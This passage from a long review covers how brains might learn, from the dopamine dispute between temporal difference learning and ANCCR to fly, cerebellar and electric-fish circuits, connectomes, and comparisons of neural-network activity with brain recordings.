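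However, the predictions of temporal difference learning depend on which states the modeller assumes. In a further test, the researchers added unpredicted rewards between trials, and the response to the cue declined. They noted that temporal difference learning predicts no decline if only the period between cue and reward is modelled as a series of states, but a defender of the theory can reject that assumption.

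### Time between rewards and the speed of learning

The same laboratory then tested an assumption that most learning models share, that more pairings of cue and reward in a given time produce more learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to associate a quarter-second tone with sucrose, and varied the time between trials from group to group. They counted a mouse as having learned once it reliably licked after the tone and before the sucrose came.

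| Gap between trials | Trials per day | Trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 seconds to 10 minutes apart, the amount mice learned per trial was proportional to the gap between trials. Mice given one-tenth as many trials in the same total time therefore learned just as much. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, when mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

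The researchers ruled out several ordinary explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice that had fifty, so freshness or thirst was not the reason. Keeping the six-trial mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning either. In the most informative control, only half of the tones brought a reward, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, compared with 94 when every tone brought a reward. The time between rewards therefore seems to control the speed of learning.

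ANCCR gives a reason for the rule. The model updates the backward association only at rewards, but it keeps updating the overall rates of cues and rewards in between. Bayes' rule combines the two properly only if both cover the same stretch of the past, so each reward has to count for more when rewards are rare. Temporal difference learning gives no such reason. When Burke and colleagues gave it a learning rate that grew with the interval, its fit improved greatly and came fairly close to ANCCR's, though a standard statistical measure still favoured ANCCR by about 16 to 1. They call this change ad hoc, which is fair, but the improved fit shows that the scaling alone does not refute the rest of the algorithm.

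The order in which dopamine signals appeared is a separate problem for the standard theory, which predicts that dips at missing rewards develop no later than responses to the cue. In the worked example, a missing drop on the second trial would already produce an error of −0.5, when the error at the tone is still zero. But in the mice rewarded on half the trials, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107.

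All of this concerns a simple association. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills need repetition for other reasons, such as learning to make fine sensory distinctions.

### The defence of temporal difference learning

Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, with the computational neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, responded to the 2022 paper with an experiment on unpredicted rewards. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice to expect water after odour A by delivering it 75 percent of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning in trials that had been blank. A second group received the same extra water, but after a new odour, C. Other mice continued as before.

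Unannounced water reduced both the licking after odour A and the dopamine response to it. With announced water, licking did not change and the dopamine response declined much less. Both groups received the same number of extra rewards, and odour A predicted water equally well in both, so the difference is hard to explain with a theory based on overall rates. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of parameters, and none reproduced the pattern.

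Temporal difference learning can reproduce this result if the interval between trials has a value. In the worked example, the error at the tone was 0.81 − 0. If free drops raise the value of the interval to 0.3, the error falls to 0.51, even though the tone predicts sugar just as well. When an odour announces the extra drop, the drop is a little further in the future, so the value of the interval rises less.

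The explanation depends on the choice of states. The model predicted no decline in either group when it had no states between trials, and a decline in both when it assumed perfect timing of the interval. The most successful version assumed that a mouse becomes gradually more confident that the next trial is about to start. The freedom to choose states makes the theory harder to refute. To address the concern that the states were hand-picked, the researchers trained small recurrent networks (networks whose activity feeds back into itself) to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. The networks developed states much like those in the most successful version and matched the mice's dopamine responses.

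A second defence of the theory comes from the circuit. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Uchida's laboratory based on 74 mice, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for where the brain does the subtraction. They first gave mice an odour followed, instead of water, by light that activated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens. Over training, the odour came to evoke dopamine, and omitting the light caused a dip in dopamine. Striatal neurons with D1 dopamine receptors, called D1 neurons, responded more and more to the odour but not to dopamine itself, as expected of a stored value.

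The researchers then activated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light, and measured the resulting dopamine. Suppose D1 activity is V, which jumps from 0 to 1, stays there, and drops back to 0, and γ is 0.53 per second. In one-second steps, the formula predicts an error of +0.53 at the start, 0.53 − 1 = −0.47 throughout the plateau, and −1 at the end. A circuit that computed only the rate of change would instead output zero during the plateau.

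Dopamine rose at the start, settled below its baseline, and dipped at the end. A formula with one temporal difference step predicted dopamine release well in data left out of the fitting (R² = 0.81, where 1 is perfect), and more complicated formulas did no better. The best estimate of the discount factor, γ, was 0.53 per second, compared with 0.56 and about 0.9 in two earlier studies of behaving mice. Because the mice in this experiment were untrained, the temporal difference subtraction seems to be built into the brain's wiring rather than learned.

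It is harder to judge how much this circuit contributes to ordinary learning, because after training with light, the response to the odour was only about 5 percent as large as the response to water. In a further experiment with real water, the researchers silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug. As expected if the region supplies the prediction, dopamine neurons then responded much more to predicted rewards, while their response to unpredicted rewards did not increase. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports Namboodiri's view that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also subtracts an earlier value from a current one.

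### What each side has left to explain

Namboodiri's laboratory has also replied to Qian's experiment. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) suggest that the mice partly treated odours A and C as the same cue. If so, every announced reward still followed that cue, which would explain why the association survived. The idea is reasonable, since Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast. But it is an addition to ANCCR, much as the variable learning rate is an addition to temporal difference learning.

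The same preprint contains a harder test for Qian's position. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sucrose half the time. One group then heard tone A without reward until they stopped licking. A second group did the same, but tone B was still followed by sucrose. When sucrose again followed A, the first group recovered within a few trials, but the second took as long as it had originally taken to learn, and 40 percent of its mice never recovered. In a third group, rewards after tone B began only once the mice had stopped responding to A, and they also relearned A slowly.

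ANCCR predicts these results because, in the model, each reward without tone A weakens the backward link from reward to A. Silencing dopamine neurons during those rewards preserved the memory. The recurrent network that had matched Qian's data did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

Defenders of temporal difference learning therefore have to explain the proportional scaling, the late dips, the growing response to random sucrose, and why rewards after one tone erase the memory of another. Supporters of ANCCR have to show independently that the mice in Qian's experiment confused the odours, explain why the scaling fails at an hour, and say how their quantity arises from the circuit that Campbell's group found. A third camp holds that dopamine sets the rate of learning. Coddington (2023) supports this view with recordings in which mice's early dopamine responses predicted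 the outcome of learning hundreds of trials later. Most of the evidence on both sides of the dispute over ANCCR comes from two laboratories testing their own theories, so an experiment they designed together would be more useful than further replies.

### Why dopamine does not settle how the cortex learns

If dopamine were exactly the temporal difference error, it would indicate whether things went better or worse than expected, and by how much, but hardly anything about which synapse was responsible. In the two-weight network, it could replace the output error of 0.6, but it would contain no information about the downstream weight of 0.8.

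Artificial systems that learn from reward with deep networks also split learning into two parts. They compute one temporal difference error at each step, then use backpropagation to work out how each weight should change. Qian's recurrent networks learned this way, and the researchers describe the training procedure as biologically implausible. The success of the dopamine theory therefore concerns the first part, computing the error.

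A brain could learn from a broadcast error alone if dopamine changed every synapse that had an eligibility trace, but it would learn inefficiently. If 5,100 of 10,000 recently active synapses helped to earn a reward and 4,900 hindered it, a burst of dopamine would strengthen them all, and the helpful ones would become stronger than the rest only over many trials. Raman and O'Leary calculated this inefficiency, which is probably milder in the striatum, close to the choice of action, than in cortical areas many synapses away from it. The opposite signals that Francioni and colleagues found in neighbouring cortical neurons suggest that the cortex has something more specific than a broadcast error.

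The dopamine signal also varies by location. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel left or right according to the side on which a striped pattern appeared. Thirty reached 70 percent accuracy, after a median of 19 days. Many developed a one-sided strategy, such as turning right when the pattern was on the right and otherwise turning left, without using the left pattern.

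In such a mouse, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, responded to the right pattern but not the left. When the mouse correctly turned left, the water brought a large dopamine response, even though the mouse was usually correct and should have expected the reward. An ordinary reward prediction error would be small in this case. If the mouse expects 0.8 from everything it knows and gets 1, the error is 0.2. Dopamine in this region instead behaved like the error of a pathway that sees only patterns and predicts 0 on that trial, which gives an error of 1.

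The researchers tested this by activating dopamine axons there after wrong choices in five one-sided mice. The mice then made more errors on trials with the pattern they used, but their other choices did not change. Giving water after wrong choices affected every kind of trial, including those with no pattern.

A simulated network reproduced these results only with two layers of adjustable weights and separate errors for separate pathways. With one layer, it did not develop one-sided strategies. With two layers and a single shared error, it learned as the mice did but responded incorrectly to the simulated stimulation. Fruit flies have a related arrangement, in which different dopamine neurons serve different groups of synapses.

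An error for each pathway is still much coarser than an error for each neuron. In the simulation, the separate errors train only the second layer, which stands for connections from cortex to striatum. The first layer, which stands for the cortex, learns by gradient descent on the total error, which brings back the weight transport problem. Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine in the striatum, not changes at cortical synapses, so their recordings did not test the first layer as a model of the cortex.

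## Circuits whose learning is well understood, and complete wiring diagrams

In a few circuits, neuroscientists know which synapses change during learning, what signal changes them, and how the change alters behaviour. None of these circuits is in the cortex. The best understood are the mushroom body of the fruit fly, the cerebellum of vertebrates, and a structure that some electric fish use to sense their surroundings.

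### Dopamine and smell in the fruit fly

Flies store most of their memories of good and bad smells in the mushroom body. Each odour activates a small set of Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that push the fly towards the odour or away from it. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, counts 5,177 Kenyon cells, 96 output neurons and 323 dopamine neurons in one adult brain. Of the dopamine neurons, 307 belong to a group that signals reward and 16 to a group that signals punishment.

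When dopamine reaches a synapse whose Kenyon cell has just fired, the synapse weakens. If a shock follows an odour, the odour loses its hold on the output neurons that would have drawn the fly towards it. *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* gives the rule as:

Δw = −α · e · R

Here R is the dopamine signal, α is the learning rate, and e is the synapse's eligibility trace, which jumps to 1 when the Kenyon cell fires and then decays.

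In the key experiment, Hige, Aso and colleagues replaced the punishment with direct activation of particular dopamine neurons, which they paired with an odour (*Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, 2015). The flies learned, and the synapses carrying that odour weakened, but only when the two events came in the right order. Glenn Turner, who led the work, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the synapses lost around 80 percent of their strength on average. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), the synapses weaken even if researchers stop the output neuron from spiking, so Hebb's rule does not explain the change.

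Modellers still disagree about the details. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) describes some models in which a contact changes only when the Kenyon cell and output neuron are active together, and others in which dopamine controls the change. The blocked-spike result counts heavily against the models that require joint activity. Of the dopamine models, some treat dopamine as the reward itself and others as a prediction error. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that contacts along a single Kenyon cell's axon can change in opposite directions, depending on how strongly each responded beforehand, so the formula is at best an average over many contacts.

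Rosenblatt's perceptron had almost the same design as the fly's mushroom body, with random connections into a large middle layer and learning at the outputs. The fly's connections into its Kenyon cells are also largely random, though there is some evidence of plasticity in that layer too.

### Climbing fibres in the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps make movements accurate. Its output cells, the Purkinje cells, receive two kinds of input. Parallel fibres carry information about what is happening, and a climbing fibre from the inferior olive, in the brainstem, occasionally sets off a large electrical event called a complex spike. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the climbing fibre provides a teaching signal, as Otis, Mathews and colleagues (2012) recount in *How do climbing fibers teach?*. In the usual version of the theory, a complex spike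 weakens the parallel fibre synapses that were active around the same time.

The standard test is eyeblink conditioning, in which a mouse sees a light shortly before a puff of air hits its eye and learns to close the eye in time. Purkinje cells in the eyelid region fire less when the eye closes, so weakening the inputs that the light activates should produce a blink. Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, replaced the puff with direct activation of climbing fibres. The activation caused almost no blink by itself, yet the mice learned to blink at the light, and they blinked later when the researchers lengthened the interval between light and activation from 300 to 500 milliseconds. Silencing the fibres during a real puff prevented learning, although the mice still blinked at the puff.

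Further evidence came by accident from some mice that had learned well from artificial stimulation but could not learn from real puffs, even with the laser off. The light-sensitive protein in their climbing fibres had reduced the number of complex spikes that a puff evoked. Using a fifth of the dose of the virus that delivers the protein restored both the spikes and the learning.

The rival theory holds that the Purkinje cells' ordinary firing, which also changes during corrective movements, provides the teaching signal. Stimulating Purkinje cells directly did teach the mice to blink, but the timing of the learned blink depended on when the stimulation began, regardless of whether the cells' ordinary firing rose or fell at that moment. Stimulating the granule cells, whose axons are the parallel fibres, changed the ordinary firing and made the mice blink, but they learned nothing from it.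 Silva and colleagues conclude that Purkinje stimulation probably works by causing events like complex spikes in the dendrites. The results are strong evidence against the rival theory in eyeblink conditioning, though they allow that parallel fibres might sometimes instruct learning in other behaviours, such as walking.

Researchers are less certain what climbing fibres signal. In most movement tasks they signal errors, but *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* describes a reward task in which rodents' climbing fibres responded to unexpected rewards and to missing ones. Climbing fibres also excite a type of interneuron that shuts off other cells that usually suppress learning. According to Duke University School of Medicine's *Hidden circuit helps the brain learn from mistakes*, this effect is strongest when several climbing fibres fire at once. A fibre's signal may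 therefore produce less learning when it arrives alone than when neighbouring fibres fire too.

### Two layers in the electric fish

The mushroom body and the cerebellar cortex can learn a great deal by changing synapses onto a single layer of cells. The electrosensory lobe of mormyrids, a family of African freshwater fish, has plastic synapses in two successive layers, so learning there involves a small version of the credit assignment problem.

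These fish detect the faint electric fields of their prey, but they also produce much larger pulses with an organ in the tail, and each pulse activates the same receptors. The lobe learns to predict the effect of the fish's own pulse and subtract it. It makes the prediction from a copy of the command that fires the organ. This copy reaches the lobe through granule cells. About 90 percent of the granule cells' synapses are on medium ganglion cells, which inhibit the lobe's output cells and so act as a hidden layer.

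Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish*, studied paralysed fish, which still issue the command to emit an electric pulse but produce none. They delivered an artificial pulse 4.5 milliseconds after each command. After an hour or more, most output cells no longer responded to the pulse. When the researchers left it out, the command alone evoked a mirror image of the original response.

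The ganglion cells fire two kinds of spike. Broad spikes, about one a second, probably start in the dendrites and cause the synapses to change. Narrow spikes, about fifty a second, start in the axon and carry the cell's message to the output cells without causing plasticity. The learning rule is anti-Hebbian, meaning that inputs active together with a broad spike weaken, and it holds the rate of broad spikes constant. If B is the sensory input that affects both kinds of spike, D is the sensory input that affects only broad spikes, G is the input from granule cells and C is a constant, then after learning:

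- drive to broad spikes: B + D + G = C
- drive to narrow spikes: B + G = C − D

Suppose C is 10 and, at the moment of the pulse, B is 1 and D is −5. Learning brings G to 14, so the drive to the narrow spikes is 15, which is 5 above its usual level. The axon therefore delivers extra inhibition when the pulse arrives, as an output cell excited by the pulse needs. Other output cells are inhibited by the pulse and need the opposite correction.

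The circuit's wiring gives learning the correct sign. Muller and colleagues filled 14 ganglion cells with dye and traced their axons. Cells in which the pulse suppressed broad spikes sent their axons mainly to the layer containing the output cells that the pulse excites, and cells with the opposite response sent theirs to the layer containing the other output cells. The researchers also injected current into an output cell to cancel the effect of the pulse, so that the pulse could not drive learning at that cell's own synapses. Much of the mirror image still appeared, so that part must have come from the hidden layer.

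Because no error signal travels back from the output cells, the correction may not be the right size. In the example, an output cell excited by 8 would be left with 3 uncancelled. In the fish, the hidden layer contributed about 1 millivolt after four minutes, compared with an original response of 1.5 millivolts. The output cells' own synapses might make up the difference, or a feedback connection might adjust it, but nobody has shown which. It is also unclear how the two classes of ganglion cell get their opposite responses.

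### What these circuits have in common with backpropagation

Teaching signals in these circuits are more specific than a single message to the whole brain. A fly's dopamine neurons reach particular compartments of the mushroom body. According to *Modulation of Complex-Spike Duration and Probability during Cerebellar Motor Learning*, a neuron in the inferior olive contacts only five to ten Purkinje cells. Each ganglion cell in the fish produces its own signal from its sensory input. This specificity comes from dedicated wiring, whereas backpropagation computes each hidden unit's error from the current strengths of the connections after it.

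The fish's circuit most closely resembles sign symmetry, since its hidden cells send corrections with the right sign but not necessarily the right size. But the fish has an easier problem than the networks trained with sign symmetry on ImageNet. All its output cells have to cancel the same predictable pulse, so evolution could build in the correct sign for each hidden cell. Evolution could not do this for reading or driving, where the useful direction of change for a cell depends on what the rest of the network has learned. A network ten layers deep would also need a separate teaching input for each layer, already suited to the task.

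### Maps of every connection

The explanation of the fish's hidden layer relied on tracing 14 axons. Making a connectome, or complete wiring diagram, requires tracing every neuron in a brain or a block of tissue. Researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from slice to slice. The first connectome, of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, took about a decade of tracing with felt-tip pens on printed images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). Software now does most of the tracing.

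| Tissue | Published | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm, nervous system | 1986 | About 300 neurons | Several thousand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,016 neurons | 548,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons | About 50 million |
| Zebrafish larva, brain | 2025 (preprint) | Over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, about one cubic millimetre | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells, including non-neurons | About 500 million |

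The mouse map, from the MICrONS project, also includes recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the animal watched videos. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the adult fly's map to include the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord.

Connectomes have taught researchers most about learning in circuits whose plasticity they already understood. A map of the electric fish's lobe, published in *Nature* in September 2026, is a good example. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, cells with fast plasticity are always paired with cells with slow plasticity. The fast cells adapt quickly but pick up random noise, and the slow ones keep the circuit's prediction stable. Physiologists had already found the two speeds, and the map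 showed how the circuit combines them.

In the cortex, a wiring diagram can test the predictions of a learning rule that was not derived from it. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, simulated 211,712 neurons of rat sensory cortex, with wiring based on measured cell shapes and densities. They added a calcium-threshold rule, set the calcium outside the cells to a level like that in a living brain, and simulated ten minutes of activity. Fewer than 18 percent of connections changed, mostly in the first minute or two, and firing rates stayed stable without any added stabilising mechanism. When the researchers applied a simple STDP rule to the same spikes, the synapses kept changing without slowing down. The simulation predicted that plasticity depends on which neurons fire together, how synapses cluster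 on dendrites, and where a connection sits in the network. The MICrONS map agreed with the predictions that the researchers could check against it. This supports the rule, but other rules might predict the same anatomy.

### Why a diagram does not contain a learning rule

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely. They used a full map of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, to simulate it running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed transistors one at a time, compared the transistors' activity with the brightness of the screen, and looked for patterns across the whole chip. Removing certain transistors stopped one game and left the others running. A similar result in a brain might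 have led to claims that the removed part was specialized for that game, but the transistors perform general operations that only that game needed. The researchers found plenty of structure, but their methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

The chip does not learn, so the study is not directly about plasticity. But the wiring was the same in all three games, and only the program in memory differed. A map of the wiring alone would therefore not show which game was running.

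Kyllmann and Keesey use the microprocessor comparison to argue for connectomes, since nobody could reverse-engineer a chip without its wiring diagram. They describe how researchers used the fly's wiring diagram to predict the role of certain neurons in seeing shapes, then confirmed the prediction by recording. Such successes concern what a circuit does with its present connections. A learning rule describes how activity changes those connections, and a single map contains neither the activity nor the change.

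In the two-weight network, backpropagation and feedback alignment changed w2 by the same amount in the first update, so even perfect measurements of w2 before and after that update could not distinguish the two algorithms. They changed w1 by different amounts, but an anatomist would need to know its starting value, the input, the error and the learning rate to tell which algorithm had produced its final value.

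Simulations of the fly's brain run into the same problem. Asis (2026), *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, began with a model of 139,248 neurons that could not learn because its synapses were fixed. Asis then added a rule that weakens each Kenyon cell synapse in proportion to the cell's firing rate times the dopamine neurons' firing rate. When the Kenyon cell fires 50 spikes a second and the dopamine neurons fire 100, a synapse loses 2.5 percent of its original strength per trial. After 30 pairings of an odour with simulated punishment, the neurons that promote approach fired 0.3 spikes a second in response to that odour, down from 11.3, while responses to other odours changed little.

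With this rule, a simulated fly stopped unlearning and relearning after one cycle. With a second rule, in which dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens the synapse, the fly completed all four cycles on the same wiring. Asis also had to make choices that the wiring map did not determine. The model left out the direct electrical coupling between some of the fly's neurons, and without a correction every odour produced nearly the same response. Asis therefore reversed the effect of 44 neurons and multiplied the strength of the connections into the Kenyon cells by eight.

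Such choices can determine what a modeller concludes about the wiring. Liu compared a model of the mushroom body with versions whose connections were shuffled. When each version had its own best settings, the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons gave memory scores 9 percentage points higher than shuffled ones. When settings were restricted to those consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring scored 9 points lower than the shuffled wiring. At the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, the model with real wiring failed to learn, which Liu attributes to a fault in the model rather than in the fly. Another result depended much less on the settings. Keeping reward and punishment dopamine on separate pathways improved learning in 88 percent of plausible settings and made it worse in none.

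### Adding activity and time

To infer a learning rule, researchers need the strength of a synapse before and after learning, and the activity in between. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so nobody can use it to map the same brain twice. MICrONS recorded activity as well as wiring, but it measured each synapse only once. Comparing maps of trained and untrained animals would help, if there were enough animals to separate the effects of training from ordinary individual differences. Even then, some learning might not be visible. In the mushroom body, much of the evidence suggests that the sending cell changes how much transmitter it releases, so a synapse could lose most of its strength and still look nearly the same under the microscope.

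Light microscopy can follow synapses in a living animal. The large-scale methods track proteins associated with synaptic strength, but Ecker and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet combine them with recordings of neural activity, and so can only guess why a synapse changed. Wright and colleagues combined synapse imaging with activity recordings in the motor cortex, but only for a few stretches of dendrite. The mushroom body would be a good place to try this on a larger scale, because researchers can choose the odour and trigger the dopamine, then check whether the method identifies a learning rule they already know.

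## Comparisons of what networks and brains represent

Neuroscientists can't yet follow all the synapses in a piece of cortex while it learns, but they can readily record how the cortex responds to a picture or a sentence after it has learned. For more than a decade, they have compared such recordings with the activity of artificial networks given the same input. Many claims that AI systems are "brain-like" come from these comparisons.

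### Translating one system's activity into the other's

A network and a brain have different numbers of units, and nobody knows in advance which unit corresponds to which neuron. Researchers therefore fit a linear map, a table of weights that turns the network's activity into a prediction of the brain's. They show the same images to both, and write the network's activity as X (one row per image, one column per unit) and the brain's as Y (one row per image, one column per recording site). They then look for the map W that minimises:

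‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without it, a network with more units than there are images could fit the recordings exactly, noise included. The researchers then apply W to images they left out of the fitting:

score = correlation(X_new · W, Y_new)

Raugel and colleagues applied this procedure to both a network's activity and its gradients. In an invented example with two network units, A and B, and one brain site, the fitting gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1.

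| New image | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.74. Its square is 0.54, so the model accounts for 54 percent of the variation in the site's response from image to image. But a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears, so no model could reach 100 percent. If only 80 percent of the variation repeats when the images are shown again, the model explains 54/80, or 68 percent, of this "explainable variance". Published scores come in all three forms, so 0.74, 54 percent and 68 percent can describe the same fit.

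A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's units contains much of the information in the neuron's response, but not that any single unit behaves like the neuron. Some network units respond mostly to faces, bodies or places, as certain areas of the human brain do. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* reports that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain areas they resemble. Researchers tested this by refitting the map without those units, then trying a map that used only those units.

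### Predicting neurons in the monkey's visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) made the method popular with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from two macaques at 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and 128 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces, in varied positions, sizes and poses against cluttered backgrounds.

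The researchers then tested thousands of networks on the same images. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among those optimised for recognition. The final network, optimised on a separate set of objects, explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. Its second-to-last layer predicted V4 best, at 51.7 percent, so the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas.

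Yamins and colleagues tested whether the network succeeded only because it sorted images into the same categories as IT. They compared it with a hypothetical model that was given every image's correct category. This model predicted IT less well than the network did and explained essentially nothing in V4.

The researchers built these candidates without backpropagation. They drew the connection weights at random and searched for the settings, including the ranges of the random draws, that gave the best recognition. The study that launched the comparison of deep networks with visual cortex therefore found a good match without backpropagation, though people now often take such matches as support for that algorithm.

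In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a public benchmark with a leaderboard where anyone can submit a network. According to *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, the benchmark combines scores for four visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) with a score for how closely the network's choices resemble a primate's. For several years, it seemed that engineers would improve models of the brain simply by improving image recognition.

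### Language models and the human brain

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and others applied the same approach to language. They compared 43 language models with recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. The best models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in the responses to sentences, but brain scans of single sentences are noisy, so only a small part of the variation is explainable. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), Schrimpf concludes that the human language system can be seen as an encoder of features, like the visual system. Asked how we can know that the match isn't superficial, Schrimpf compares the method to finding similar activity in two human brains.

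Researchers have also used language models to change brain activity. Seminar slides from the Swiss university EPFL (2025) cite an experiment by Greta Tuckute and others as evidence that language models can control neural activity without surgery. The researchers fitted a map from a language model to brain responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to pick new sentences that should strongly excite or quiet the brain's language areas. In people who had not taken part in the fitting, the sentences chosen to excite these areas raised activity by about 86 percent over ordinary sentences, and those chosen to quiet them almost eliminated the response. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers made their predictions before measuring the responses, and tested them on sentences chosen for their extreme predicted effects.

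Language models can predict the brain's response to pictures. HealthCapital's *Language models from artificial intelligence can predict how the human brain responds* describes such a result by Adrien Doerig and others. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested whether such results show that human vision is organised around language, using 1,000 captioned photographs and recordings from four people and six macaques. Language models that received only the captions predicted activity in the visual cortex of both species in a very similar pattern. Macaques have no language, so linguistic processing in the visual cortex cannot explain the models' success. Captions are enough to predict the responses because they describe what is in a picture, which is also what the later visual areas respond to.

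The match also weakens when researchers choose sentences that separate word order from vocabulary. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study that used pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". When the meaning depended on word order, language models organised the sentences quite differently from people. This difference seldom shows up in ordinary text, because the words alone usually make it clear who did what.

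### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights often predicts neural responses surprisingly well, because fitting the map from its units to a neuron's response is itself a form of learning, much like the learning at the output of Rosenblatt's perceptron. If a random network has thousands of units, some weighted sum of them will often track the neuron's response.

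Ebrahim Feghhi, Jonathan Kao and others showed in 2024 that comparisons between language models and brains depend heavily on how sentences are divided between fitting and testing. Earlier studies had divided them at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could appear in both sets. Because brain activity drifts slowly, a feature that recorded only which sentences were close together in time predicted the responses better than the language models did. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences in the same set, an untrained model explained nothing that sentence length and position in the passage did not already explain. Those two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the trained models' success, and context and sentence structure accounted for only a small part.

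In vision models, training affects more than the average score for predicting brain responses. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many tasks with an untrained network of the same design. In most of the trained networks, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the layer that best predicted V1, which comes before V4 in the visual pathway. In the untrained network, the same layer best predicted both areas. Published scores should therefore include an untrained baseline, and the order of the layers is often more informative than the score.

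### Grid cells and the choice of target

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a regular triangular lattice. Several groups trained networks to track their position from their own movements, found units with similar lattices, and suggested that this task explains why the brain has grid cells.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training more than 11,000 such networks with different settings. According to Trafton's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*, very few networks developed grid-like units without very specific constraints that biological systems lack. The task alone was thus not enough to produce grid cells, and much depended on how the modeller had encoded the correct position that the network had to report.

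Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others, who had produced some of the original networks, replied that grid cells appear exactly when their earlier theory predicts them. In defending the theory, they also conceded that the form of the training target matters as well as the task. Their explanation therefore depends on whether the brain uses a target of that form, which physiologists would have to establish separately.

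### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Two inputs are metamers for a system if they differ physically but produce the same response in it. For a unit that adds two numbers, (2, 3) and (5, 0) are metamers because both give 5. In 2023 Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and others made metamers for whole networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer responded as it did to a natural image or sound.

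The network classified each metamer as the original object, but people often could not recognise it, especially when the researchers had matched a late layer. Other networks usually failed to recognise it too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks detect. Training networks to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, made the metamers easier for people to recognise. But a network's score on brain benchmarks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were.

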